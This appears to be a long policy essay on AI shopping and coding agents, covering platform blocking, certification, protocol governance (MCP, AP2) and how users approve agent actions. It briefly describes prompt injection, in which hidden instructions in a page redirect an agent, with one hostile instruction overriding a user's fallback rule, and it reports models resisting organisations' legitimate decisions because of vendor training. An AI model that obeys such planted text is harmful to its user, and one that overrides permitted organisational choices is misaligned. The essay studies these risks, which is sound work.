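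The user, the agent's provider and the platform earn a total of 100 by cooperating, whether or not the platform can block the agent. If it can, it receives 33.3, and the user and provider together receive 66.7. If the user and provider can instead earn 60 without the platform's consent, the platform adds only 40 when it joins last, so its share falls to 13.3 and theirs rises to 86.7. The power to block changes the split because it affects what the user and provider can earn without an agreement.

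The split affects what people are willing to build. The provider's share is 33.3 in the first case and 43.3 in the second. If adapting its agent to the site costs 40, the provider will do the work only in the second case, even though the work creates far more value than it costs in both cases. Economists call this problem hold-up. The platform could promise to be reasonable, but the provider has little protection if the platform later breaks that promise.

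In Zhang and Xu's own model, the user and the platform can also create some value without the agent, as when the mother shops by hand. If shopping by hand is worth 40 in the illustration, a platform with the power to block gets 40, the user 40 and the provider 20. If access is protected, the platform gets 20, the user 50 and the provider 30. A platform with a good shopping assistant of its own can therefore offer an outside provider less, because the user needs that provider less.

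The Ninth Circuit strengthened Perplexity's position by increasing what the company and its users could achieve without Amazon's consent. Each new technical barrier or contract claim reduces what they can achieve.

### Three ways to allocate control

Under platform control, the platform may refuse any agent for any reason, which discourages users and providers from investing. Under user control, the account holder may use any agent she likes within her existing rights, which leaves the provider with too little reason to prevent harm to the platform or to strangers. Under certified delegation, the platform may shut out an agent that fails a published safety standard, but it can't refuse one that meets the standard merely for being automated.

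Zhang and Xu simulate the three using assumed numbers and measure how much value each loses compared with an ideal in which all parties invest the amount that is best for everyone.

| Regime | Who decides whether the agent may enter | Loss compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Platform control | The platform | 19.5% |
| User control | The user | 17.5% |
| Certified delegation | The user if the agent meets the standard, otherwise the platform | 9.5% |

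These figures are not estimates about Amazon. Some of the published results don't follow from the paper's formulas. Recalculating from the investments it lists gives losses of about 21%, 19% and 12%, and the ranking doesn't change.

User control achieves little on its own. Most of the improvement under certification comes from the standard, which makes the provider invest almost twice as much as it would under either alternative. In the model, a single investment makes the agent both safer and better at its job. In Zhang and Xu's example of a shopping site, better performance accounts for $3.73 billion of the yearly gain and lower risk for $0.05 billion, on an assumed scale. But safety work such as keeping audit logs won't necessarily help an agent find a better laptop. If safety work is mostly a cost, certification would produce a much smaller gain than it does in the simulation. Zhang and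 Xu acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects.

A provider must also find certification worth paying for. In the illustration above, protected access is worth 10 to the provider, the difference between 43.3 and 33.3. If meeting the standard costs more than that, the provider will stay uncertified and go without protected access. Zhang and Xu find that their best standard is stricter than providers would meet voluntarily, so it might require subsidies or reduced fees.

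The right answer also depends on the service. They contrast shopping with a closed social network, modeled on the dispute between the Chinese messaging app WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao. At the assumed scale, user control is worth $0.52 billion a year more than platform control in shopping, but only $0.07 billion more in the social network. There, an agent would handle messages from people who never agreed to the agent being there.

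### The platforms' case for refusing agents

Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Constantin quotes an Amazon spokesperson who wants agents to "operate openly". Asking agents to identify themselves is reasonable, because a platform that can't tell an agent from a person can't apply different limits to it, warn its users of a known flaw or trace a bad order to the software that placed it.

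Agents can make fraud harder to detect. Shops identify stolen accounts partly by behaviour that doesn't fit the customer, such as opening pages faster than a person could. If many honest customers use agents, their accounts will show the same signs, and shops will have to block legitimate orders or let more fraudulent ones through. This would also harm customers who never use an agent.

An agent inside an account is also a security risk. Zhang and Xu list stolen credentials and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a page or message to make the agent act against its user. The mother might accept that risk for herself, but Amazon would still have to deal with any disputed orders. Heavy automated traffic can also slow a site for everyone.

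In its letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) objected that the company's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. Perplexity says that credentials stay on the user's device. Amazon later said that Meta's agent, Muse, appeared to capture and store credentials, but Meta says the agent can't see them. Users can't easily check either company's assurances. Chen (2026), in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, reports that Perplexity faced a class action in November 2026 over whether a Comet setting that governs access to browsing history works as it should. The claims are unproven, but they concern the kind of problem Amazon had warned about.

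The strongest argument against leaving the decision to users alone is that their accounts can contain other people's data. The mother's account may include her sister's address and a record of presents she has sent to friends, and a screenshot could pass this information to the agent's provider. She can agree to share her own data, but she can't agree for her sister or her friends.

Amazon also has commercial reasons. It told Perplexity that Comet worsens the shopping experience, for example by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery. This may be true, but the mother can judge for herself whether she minds. TechSpot reports that Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in the previous year, about a tenth of its revenue. An agent that goes straight to a product sees fewer advertisements than a person who browses, and in the mock-shop experiments, a "Sponsored" tag made agents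 less likely to buy. Amazon also has its own assistants, including "Buy For Me", which lets people shop for other brands in its app.

A platform with commercial motives for excluding agents can still have valid security concerns. Goldman observes that server owners need the power to exclude people to stop hostile attacks, but will also claim more of that power than they need. One test is whether a platform would admit an outside agent that identified itself, protected data and met every rule the platform's own assistant has to meet. If it would still refuse, security probably isn't the main reason.

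The comparison with restaurants is also incomplete. A delivery app resells the restaurant's food under its own arrangement with the diner. An agent using the mother's account orders from Amazon in her name, at Amazon's price, and Amazon delivers the order. A closer comparison might be a shop that serves her but not the assistant she sends with her card, though even that shop might reasonably want to know who the assistant is.

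### Who would decide which agents qualify

Whoever sets and applies the standard would take over much of the platform's power to refuse. Zhang and Xu consider three candidates.

A platform knows best how its systems work, how they are attacked and where they are weak. But it could write rules that only its own assistant or a paying partner can meet. Amazon, for example, would be judging competitors to its own products. Zhang and Xu think letting a platform write the rules is suitable only for low-risk uses where it has little reason to exclude anyone.

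A government agency would have legal authority and less of a commercial interest. But agents and attacks change quickly, and an agency might take months to update a rule. It might also lack the technical knowledge to judge whether a platform's stated reason for refusing an agent is genuine.

Zhang and Xu favour independent technical auditors under public oversight, at least where the platform competes with the agents it would otherwise judge. The auditors would check that an agent has the user's explicit permission, stops when the user withdraws it, collects only the data it needs, respects limits on traffic and keeps reliable logs. Approval would cover particular tasks, so an agent approved to compare laptops would need further approval to pay for one. A platform could suspend a certified agent in an emergency, but would have to record its evidence and allow an appeal. They would also divide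 liability for failures among the provider, platform, user and certifier.

Independent auditors can still come under the influence of those they regulate. If providers choose and pay them, a lenient auditor may attract more business. If the largest platforms supply most of the technical advice, the rules may come to favor them. Even honest auditors will sometimes pass a dangerous agent and fail a safe one.

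A strict standard may also favour large providers. Meta or Google could spread the fixed costs of certification over millions of users, unlike a small company that makes agent advocates or someone who runs an open-weight model on her own computer. Zhang and Xu's requirements also depend on a provider that can keep logs, respond to incidents and accept liability. A home-built agent has no such provider, so certification could exclude the users who depend least on any company. A lighter process for low-risk tasks would help, as would certified software that anyone could install.

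Certification would also settle only whether an agent may use a site. The platform would still choose which products appear and in what order, so the mother's certified agent might get into the shop but find the laptop she wanted on the fourth page of results. The platform could redesign its pages so that agents work badly, much as browser makers have limited ad blockers without banning them.

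## Who sets the technical standards that agents must follow?

Google limited ad blockers by changing what browser extensions could do. Extensions, which are small programs that add features to a browser, can use only the operations that the browser's interface offers. In 2019 Google announced that its Chrome browser would replace one of these operations with a more restricted one. Every ad blocker on Chrome lost some of its abilities, although Google didn't ban any of them.

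AI agents face the same kind of limit. If a shop's connection for agents supports searching and ordering but not cancelling, no agent can cancel an order through it, however good its model or loyal its provider. The mother could switch agents, but her new agent couldn't cancel through it either. The people who design an interface or protocol therefore have power over the users of every agent that depends on it.

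In *Agentic AI*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) compare four older technologies that were also promoted as acting for their users: ad blockers, spam filters, recommender systems and robo-advisers. They ask who decided what these tools could do, and whether people could join together to challenge those decisions.

### What every agent depends on

Gamba and colleagues identify three points of control:

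- **What an agent runs on**, such as a browser, a server or a protocol. This determines whether the mother's agent can place an order at all.
- **What it can know.** If no shop publishes return rates, her agent can't avoid a laptop that buyers often send back.
- **What it optimises for.** "Best" could mean the cheapest adequate laptop or the one that earns the provider most.

People can disagree about all three. Gamba and colleagues call it "depoliticization" when someone settles such a disagreement by building one answer into the technology. The answer then looks like an engineering detail, and anyone who objects must first show that somebody made a choice.

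### How ad blockers lost ground in Chrome

A web page usually tells the browser to fetch its advertisements from other addresses. An ad blocker needs a list of what to block, which it uses to cancel requests to known advertising addresses and hide any empty or remaining ad spaces.

The most widely used list was EasyList, which a few volunteers maintained with suggestions from the public. Anyone could read it, argue for a change, or copy it and run a different version. But mistaken entries could stay on it for weeks or months.

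In 2011 Eyeo, the company behind the popular Adblock Plus, began letting through advertisements that met its criteria for size, placement and labelling. It charged larger advertisers for the exemption. Publishers challenged ad blocking in German courts, which upheld both the blocking and the fees. The dispute then shifted from whether people could block advertisements to which advertisements qualified for an exemption and at what price. Raymond Hill, who developed the rival blocker uBlock Origin, refused to take part and let users choose their own lists and rules.

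Some publishers also responded with software that detected ad blockers, and the makers of filter lists found ways around it. Gamba and colleagues argue that this contest had little effect compared with the actions of industry bodies and browser makers.

In 2017 the Coalition for Better Ads, an industry group co-founded by Google, published standards for unacceptable advertisements, based on consumer surveys. Consumer organisations and the volunteers who maintained ad-blocking filter lists had no formal seat in the group. Chrome began enforcing the standards for all its users in 2019, including those who had never installed an ad blocker. Google, the largest seller of online advertising, now largely decided what Chrome would filter by default.

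The new extension system, Manifest V3, came next. Previously, an extension could inspect each request as the browser made it and decide whether to cancel it. Under Manifest V3, the extension gives Chrome a limited number of rules in advance, and Chrome applies them.

| | Filter lists, 2006–2011 | Chrome, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What blockers run on | An interface that lets extensions cancel any request | An interface that accepts a capped set of rules |
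| What they can know | Public lists that anyone can copy and change | The same lists, which Chrome can't run in full |
| What they aim for | Users and volunteers decide what to block | An industry group defines acceptable advertising |

Google gave security and speed as its reasons. The old interface also let malicious extensions inspect people's traffic, and filtering by extensions could slow the browser. Research on EasyList found that about 90% of the list's rules for blocking requests went unused in typical browsing, which gives some support to the speed argument.

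Gamba and colleagues reply that Google still chose among workable designs and had a commercial interest in the result. Firefox kept the old interface, and uBlock Origin still works fully there, so Google had an alternative, though it may not have been as safe. Developers also disagree about how much blocking ability Chrome users lost in practice. But users lost control whatever Google's motives were, and a user who switches to Firefox escapes the limit without changing it for anyone else.

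### Better spam filters and fewer ways to object

In the late 1990s, volunteer groups such as Spamhaus kept public blocklists of addresses that sent spam. Anyone who ran a mail server could use the lists. The criteria were fairly open, and a blocked sender could ask for removal or argue the case in public. But the lists could be unfair, because some blocked whole regions or internet providers over a few offenders.

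From the mid-2000s, criminals sent spam from large networks of hijacked home computers. Email providers responded with software trained on huge numbers of messages to recognise spam. This favoured Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, which had the most data. Companies also began to coordinate through an industry forum, M3AAWG, which restricts membership and doesn't publish its proceedings.

Spam in people's inboxes fell sharply. But small senders now struggle to get legitimate mail delivered, and the large providers don't explain why they reject it. Gamba and colleagues' main finding, drawn from this history, is that a technology can work better for each user while people lose the ability to collectively challenge its rules.

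Better classifiers are the obvious rival explanation, since volunteer lists couldn't keep up with industrial spam and providers replaced them with classifiers that could. Gamba and colleagues accept that the classifiers worked better, but point out that they also made filtering depend on data that outsiders couldn't see. They admit that their cases can't show whether inboxes could have improved without this dependence. Providers could probably have kept their classifiers and given rejected senders a better way to appeal, although detailed explanations would also have helped spammers.

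The gains and losses also fell mostly on different people. Ordinary users got cleaner inboxes, while mail administrators and small senders lost influence that most users had never used.

### Recommender systems and robo-advisers

Platforms have always controlled the recommender systems that choose which videos or products people see. Around 2011 or 2012, YouTube stopped ranking videos mainly by clicks and began to favour those that kept people watching. This may have helped users, because misleading titles had attracted clicks to poor videos, but longer viewing also meant more advertising. Users could not vote on the change or install a different ranking.

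Gamba and colleagues argue that users didn't choose these systems just by staying with them, because nobody offered them a choice between meaningfully different rankings. A browser extension can re-sort a feed, but only using items the platform has already picked. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires very large platforms to offer at least one ranking option that doesn't rely on profiling, but early audits found that platforms had done little to implement this requirement.

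Robo-advisers are online services that ask clients about their finances and attitude to risk, then invest their money. They gave people with small savings cheap, diversified portfolios. But audits between 2018 and 2020 found that some questions had no visible effect on the result, and that two firms could give the same client the same risk label but very different portfolios. Defaults also strongly influenced what people held. On one platform, investors who had previously held only shares stayed at the default of 50% shares.

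Financial regulators already had rules about whose interests an adviser must serve, and procedures for changing those rules. In the United States, regulators invite public comment on rule changes, and people can challenge the outcome in court. European rules forced firms to reveal more about how they assessed clients, but firms kept much of their discretion because they designed the questionnaires and defaults. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed applying conflict-of-interest rules to the algorithms themselves, then withdrew the proposal in 2025 after the industry objected.

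### What people need to challenge a standard

Gamba and colleagues use these histories to derive three conditions for an effective collective challenge. Outsiders must be able to see enough of the technology to judge it, have somewhere to run an alternative, and have a formal way to contest the rules.

| | Can outsiders see enough? | Can they run an alternative? | Can they contest the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
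| Ad blockers | Yes, from ordinary web pages | Yes on Firefox, only partly on Chrome | Yes for filter lists, no for the Coalition's standards |
| Spam filters | Not since filtering came to rely on private data | Yes, but without the data it is no longer enough | Yes for early blocklists, no in the industry forum |
| Recommender systems | No | No | No |
| Robo-advisers | Partly, because of European rules | No | Yes, through regulators |

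Losing one condition does less damage than losing all three. Manifest V3 left the filter lists intact, so people could still use them in Firefox. But when spam filtering moved to private data, anyone trying to revive the old blocklists would have lacked the information to make them work.

### What the Model Context Protocol standardises

The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* points out that a model without tools can only suggest steps. The user has to open the calendar or send the email herself. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect models with outside services. A service runs a program called a server, which lists the tools it offers and the information each one needs. The agent's software, called a client, connects to the server and uses those tools. A shop could offer one tool for searching its laptops and another for placing an order,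 without building a separate connection for every agent.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot adopted MCP within about a year. Developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers by December 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025).

Gamba and colleagues argue that MCP settles what counts as a tool, which data can pass between an agent and a service, and what permission this requires. Such choices can affect who takes part. Services normally register software before it connects to them, but MCP lets clients and servers connect without any earlier contact. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, explains that attackers can exploit this to trick users into granting access. MCP's maintainers are working on the problem, and one proposed remedy is a registry of trusted software. A registry might well make agents safer, but whoever ran it could also exclude a small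 company's agent or one that somebody had built at home.

Much of the power over what an agent can do still lies outside the protocol. MCP sets out how a shop describes a tool, but the shop decides whether to offer one. Most people use agents that a provider hosts, and the provider also decides which servers those agents may contact.

Even an agent that followed its user's values perfectly would face these limits. Gamba and colleagues argue that training a model to follow those values is a separate task from keeping the rules open to challenge, because an agent can serve its user only with the tools and data available to it.

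### Who governs the protocol

In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which belongs to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Membership of the foundation costs money, and larger payments buy more influence. The Agentic AI Foundation lists four tiers:

| Tier | Dues for existing Linux Foundation members | Place on the governing board |
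|---|---|---|
| Platinum, at most eight members | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat |
| Gold | $200,000 | Can nominate candidates for a shared seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on size | No seat |
| Associate, for non-profits, universities and public bodies | Free | No seat and no vote |

The Agentic AI Foundation's eight founding Platinum members were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In July 2026 its *Governing Board* page listed representatives of all of them except Block, plus one from Shopify for the Gold members. Nalley, the board's chair, works for Amazon Web Services. Two months later, its parent company, Amazon, was blocking outside agents from its shop.

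Companies evidently think membership gives them influence. Fempel (2026), in *SAP at the Agentic AI Foundation*, explains that the software company SAP joined within days of the launch because the rules were still being written and it wanted to be involved.

The foundation grew from 49 members at launch to 305 by October 22, 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026). In August it took over Agent2Agent, a protocol Google created to let agents communicate with one another (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*). It now hosts widely used rules for how agents connect to services and how they deal with other agents. It also has a working group on commerce, which covers how agents authorise payments, among other subjects. The group's chair is from Shopify, which supplies software to merchants, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups* page.

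Some public-interest bodies have joined too. TechIntelPro reported in May 2026 that Consumer Reports, which tests products for consumers, had become an Associate. The US standards agency NIST and the Mozilla Corporation, which makes Firefox, later joined at the same tier, which carries no vote. The Gates Foundation joined as a Gold member, which lets it nominate someone for the shared seat, though its mission is to reduce poverty and disease rather than to represent people who use agents.

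### Who decides what the protocol says

The board controls the budget, admits members and approves new projects, but Model Context Protocol (2025) states that each project keeps "full autonomy" over its technical direction. The project's rules don't support Gamba and colleagues' claim that membership tier decides the outcome of proposed changes to MCP.

The Model Context Protocol's governance rules give individuals authority over the standard's text. Anyone can propose a change to the standard. Core Maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals, and two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision. The Lead Maintainers also appoint and remove the Core Maintainers, and only they can propose changes to the governance rules. No company has a reserved seat, and maintainers keep their roles when they change jobs. The project chose this arrangement partly to "prevent capture by any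 single organization", according to Model Context Protocol.

Companies can still have influence through their employees. Nalley identifies one Lead Maintainer, David Soria Parra, and one Core Maintainer, Paul Carleton, as Anthropic staff. Another Core Maintainer, Nick Cooper, works for OpenAI and represents it on the foundation's board. An employer can't formally tell these maintainers how to vote, but it pays their salaries and probably shapes which problems they notice first.

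The stronger part of Gamba and colleagues' criticism is that users have no formal standing in either body. Consumer Reports could submit a proposal and argue for it in public, but it could not appeal if the maintainers rejected the proposal or adopted a change that harmed users. Other standards bodies have at least committed in writing to putting users first. The Internet Architecture Board tells protocol designers to favour end users when interests conflict, and the World Wide Web Consortium's design principles rank users above website authors and browser makers.

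Gamba and colleagues want the foundation to give user and public-interest representatives formal standing, and to let people contest a change on the grounds that it harms users. They also want outside parties, including public bodies, to be able to read records of what agents do. Their comparison with the SEC suggests that formal standing would help, but robo-advisers kept a good deal of discretion even under regulators with legal powers. A voluntary foundation would have less power to make companies comply.

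### How well the older technologies predict what happens to agents

Like ad blockers and spam filters, agents act for users among companies whose interests may differ from theirs. But industry bodies have moved faster with agents. EasyList ran for five years before Eyeo introduced paid exemptions, and public spam blocklists ran for about eight before the industry set up a forum. MCP moved to a foundation led by large companies 13 months after its release, so there was never a period when users or volunteers set the rules.

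But MCP constrains agents less than Chrome constrained ad blockers. A blocker on Chrome has to use Chrome's interface, while an agent can bypass MCP and click through a shop's ordinary pages, as agents did for most of the orders Forter tracked in late November 2026. MCP would matter much more if shops blocked agents from those pages and admitted only those that used an approved protocol.

MCP's specification also has an open licence, so anyone can copy and change it. That right is less useful than the right to copy EasyList was, because a new version of a protocol works only if both agents and shops adopt it. A person could use her own filter list without anyone else's cooperation.

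The companies on the board compete with one another, which may stop any one of them from shaping the rules to suit itself. Competitors can also cooperate in ways that help users. In January 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic launched a shared extension to MCP that lets one interactive tool, such as a form or a dashboard, work in both ChatGPT and Claude, which should make it slightly easier for users to switch. But rivals can still agree on rules that suit all of them and harm users, as the advertising industry arguably did in the Coalition for Better Ads.

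Gamba and colleagues' sample is also too small to show how likely any outcome is. They chose four cases, all from the United States and Europe, and derived their three conditions from the same cases that illustrate them. Spam filtering is the only case in which users clearly got better results while collective challenge collapsed. They do say what would count against their account, such as a case in which people easily regained control after losing it over several of these points at once.

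Agents might eventually provide such a case, since they can write software for people who can't program. Gamba and colleagues ask whether an ordinary user could have an agent build her a browser from Chromium, the public code behind Chrome, with the kind of ad blocking that Firefox still allows. She would no longer depend on Google's extension rules, but her agent's provider could refuse the task, and websites could block the new browser.

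## How much control do people keep by instructing, approving or overriding their agents?

A user tells her agent what to do and can often approve or stop its next action, even though she can't change Chrome's rules or a shop's terms on her own. How much control this gives her depends on what her instructions leave open and on whether she would notice a bad proposal.

### What instructions leave open

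The mother asks for a laptop for less than $800. She hasn't said whether a refurbished one would do, whether her son minds a heavy machine, or whether the shop may charge for returns. She could add all this and still leave something out, because a request, like a contract, can't cover every case. Whoever settles the open questions has residual control. In this case, that is mostly the agent, along with the companies that trained and configured it.

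Longer instructions can also conflict. Suppose she wants plenty of memory and delivery by Monday, but no laptop under $800 offers both, so the agent has to break one of her conditions. Yamazaki (2026) argues in *Who Decides the Trade-off?* that chance partly determines how current agents resolve such conflicts, because language models generate their output with some randomness. The same agent might go over budget today and miss the deadline tomorrow, and nobody could reconstruct why.

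Yamazaki ran 2,956 trials on two leading models. Adding one fallback instruction for such conflicts cut the rate of deviation from 84% to 0%, but a single hostile instruction undid this and raised the rate to 100%. A seller could try to hide an instruction like that in a product page. Yamazaki therefore wants users to commit to a trade-off in advance, in a form that later text can't override. The mother might tell the agent to give up the delivery date first, then the memory, and never the budget, but this would protect her only in the conflicts she had thought of.

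### What a vendor's training rules out

Organisations that buy AI systems to support decisions write their own instructions too, but they can't change how the vendor trained the model. *Behavioural feasible set* uses 20 business dilemmas to test how much this limits them. In one, a company finds contamination in its food that is below the legal limit but rising. The model can recommend that the company keep producing and monitor the levels, or halt production and look for the source.

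In the study, Taejin Park put each dilemma to four models 50 times in neutral wording, then repeated the test under three kinds of pressure: a duty to shareholders, an imminent bankruptcy and competition from rivals. A reversal means that a model that had favoured the cautious option recommended the other one more than half the time under pressure.

| Model | Dilemmas in which it favoured the cautious option at first | Reversals under pressure |
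|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before the vendor's final training | 10 of 20 | 67% |
| The same model after that training | 19 of 20 | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 2% |

Comparing the two versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, suggests that the final training causes most of this rigidity, since the versions otherwise share the same design. The final training also changed which group the model ranked first when Park asked the models to rank five groups affected by a decision. The share of rankings with shareholders first fell from 69% to 28%, while the share with customers first rose from 8% to 42%.

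Park uses a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities to explain why firm defaults are hard to shift. If a model picks the cautious option with probability p, the smallest change that would bring it to even odds is

½ × ln(1 ÷ (4 × p × (1 − p)))

This is 0.51 when p is 90% and 1.61 when p is 99%, so a model that starts out only slightly more certain needs about three times as large a push.

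Park tested small models, and the prompts applied pressure without stating a rule. A company that told the model exactly how to decide might get further. Many people would be glad that a model doesn't give way over contaminated food, but its resistance is a problem when an organisation has a good reason for the option it resists. Park's example is a firm that must by law allocate scarce medical resources by clinical criteria, while the vendor has trained the model against anything that resembles discrimination. The firm can accept the model's limits, change vendor, take AI out of the decision or, if it has the expertise, retrain an open-weight model.

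### Approving each purchase

In principle, approval lets a user correct mistakes in her instructions. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13, 2026 for US subscribers to its Pro plan, requires approval for every purchase. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user adds a card once and has one of OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, help with a purchase. She then reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and confirms with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan. The Wallet pays with a token that stands in for her card number and produces a record of the purchase.

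OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) states that the Wallet requires a security check for every purchase. Wahba described the Wallet as letting agents pay within limits that the customer sets, which fits OpenAI's plans better than the product it launched. According to Steele, OpenAI expects that over time users will approve purchases in advance by setting spending limits, product categories or time periods. Fortune (2026) reports that Visa similarly expects people to approve most agent purchases themselves at first.

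Wagman argues that requiring approval for every purchase is a safeguard that won't last and shouldn't. An agent that needs such approval is, in her words, "a faster checkout button, not an agent". She expects people to approve instructions that set out what an agent may do, instead of approving each transaction.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate by ratifying rules, and proposes a "delegation envelope" for AI agents. An agent acts alone inside the envelope and must ask at the boundary. Outside the envelope, it must refer the matter to someone or do nothing. The more serious the action, the more certain the system must be that the action falls inside the envelope.

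### How a signed mandate works

If nobody approves the purchase itself, the shop needs some other evidence that the user wanted it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, supplies this with mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the steps for a purchase that the user doesn't watch:

1. The agent works out what the user wants and drafts the conditions, such as one laptop for at most $800.
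2. A "trusted surface", which must be ordinary software and not a language model, shows her the conditions and obtains her signature. This produces open mandates, which name no particular order. They contain a key that identifies her agent, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. The agent finds a laptop, and the shop sends back a signed description of the order.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that exact order. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the order, ties the mandates to it.
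5. The shop and the payment firms use ordinary code to check that the order meets her conditions.

In AP2, each order needs a Checkout Mandate for the shop and a Payment Mandate for the firms that handle the money. When the user is present, she sees and approves the final order herself, so the order doesn't need an open mandate. An earlier description of AP2 used the names Intent Mandate for the conditions and Cart Mandate for the final basket.

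Unlike an instruction in a chat, the scheme guarantees the user protection against some failures. An agent that misread a price or followed a hidden instruction couldn't spend $1,200 under an $800 mandate, because the shop's software would reject the order regardless of why the agent placed it.

### What the signature can't prove

The signature shows that somebody approved certain conditions, but the agent wrote them. If the agent misunderstood the request, the user has to spot the mistake when she sees the mandate. The signature also isn't always made with the user's own key. AP2 lets shops and payment firms rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead, and they then depend on the provider's word that she agreed.

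A mandate is also limited to conditions that software can check. AP2 lets developers add new kinds of condition, but each needs a defined method for testing whether an order meets it. A price limit is easy to test, but "sturdy enough for a boy who drops things" is hard to test, even though the mother may care more about sturdiness than about the last $50 of the price.

In Wagman's example, an agent books a family holiday on a budget of $5,000. It chooses non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts an offer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags. The family authorised every payment, and every company delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman wants mandates to record priorities, acceptable trade-offs and the situations in which the agent must ask, such as before it books anything non-refundable. A rule about non-refundable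 bookings seems easy to write in code, but priorities are much harder, and the family can't learn from a mandate which better hotels the agent passed over.

### How people approve in practice

The best data on approval come from programmers, who began using agents earlier than most people. A coding agent may ask permission to run a command, read a file or install software, sometimes dozens of times in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests.

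People tend to give agents more freedom as they gain experience with them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped checking every step and started watching for problems instead.

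A high approval rate could mean that people are careless or that the agent mostly asks to do sensible things, so measuring control requires including a request that people ought to refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

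Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company published these figures to justify making the check the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had little of their own to lose. The developer Simon Willison agrees that constant confirmation wears people out, but points out that the check missed 11% of the commands.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't. The survey can't show why, and its sample isn't representative, but it suggests that warning people about the risks won't be enough.

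People are more critical when they can see what they are agreeing to. Claude Code users rejected only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. Some of these rejections were probably requests for small changes. Still, a plan describes an outcome the user cares about, which a line of code in a permission box often doesn't.

### Do rules set in advance work better?

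Wagman's argument implies that people could set sensible rules once and leave the agent alone. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved actions one by one. A second had an AI model review them. The third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

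People who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested activity, 20 percentage points less than those who approved each action and about 15 points less than the AI reviewer. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, people had approved 133 when asked.

At four rules each, 140 rules means 35 people. Each faced seven unrequested actions, so about 60% of those actions went through. By the same arithmetic, people who approved everything one at a time still let through roughly 40%. They did much better than Anthropic's testers. Ordinary people may judge an unwanted email more easily than programmers judge a command, and 18 requests are less tiring than 50.

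Yan compared whole designs, so we can't tell whether writing the rules made people less careful later. But the result is evidence against the idea that having users approve actions when they instruct the agent will by itself give them more control. A rule spares a tired person a decision only if she was willing to commit to "never" or "allow" when she wrote it.

Providers are moving approval from users to their own software. Anthropic made its automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Users can add actions that the check must always block, and can switch to another mode. The check may well protect most users better than they protected themselves, but the company now largely decides which of an agent's actions deserve a person's attention.

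### When a recommendation counts as the decision

The same problem arises when an employee approves a system's recommendation about somebody else. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company might hope to avoid this rule by having someone sign the result.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered such an arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told the applicant the score and roughly how it was calculated, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

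The court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges also thought that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in the law, because the lender generally couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, would have had no duty to.

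The ruling comes close to treating real authority as the legal test, because the court considered what follows from a score and gave little weight to who formally refuses the loan. It could apply to an agent that ranks job applicants for a manager who nearly always takes the top one. It wouldn't apply to the purchase of a laptop, which has no comparable effect on anyone. The court set no figure for how strongly a decision must draw on a score. European data protection authorities had already advised that human review changes a decision's status only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to overturn it.

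### Adviser, coach or delegate

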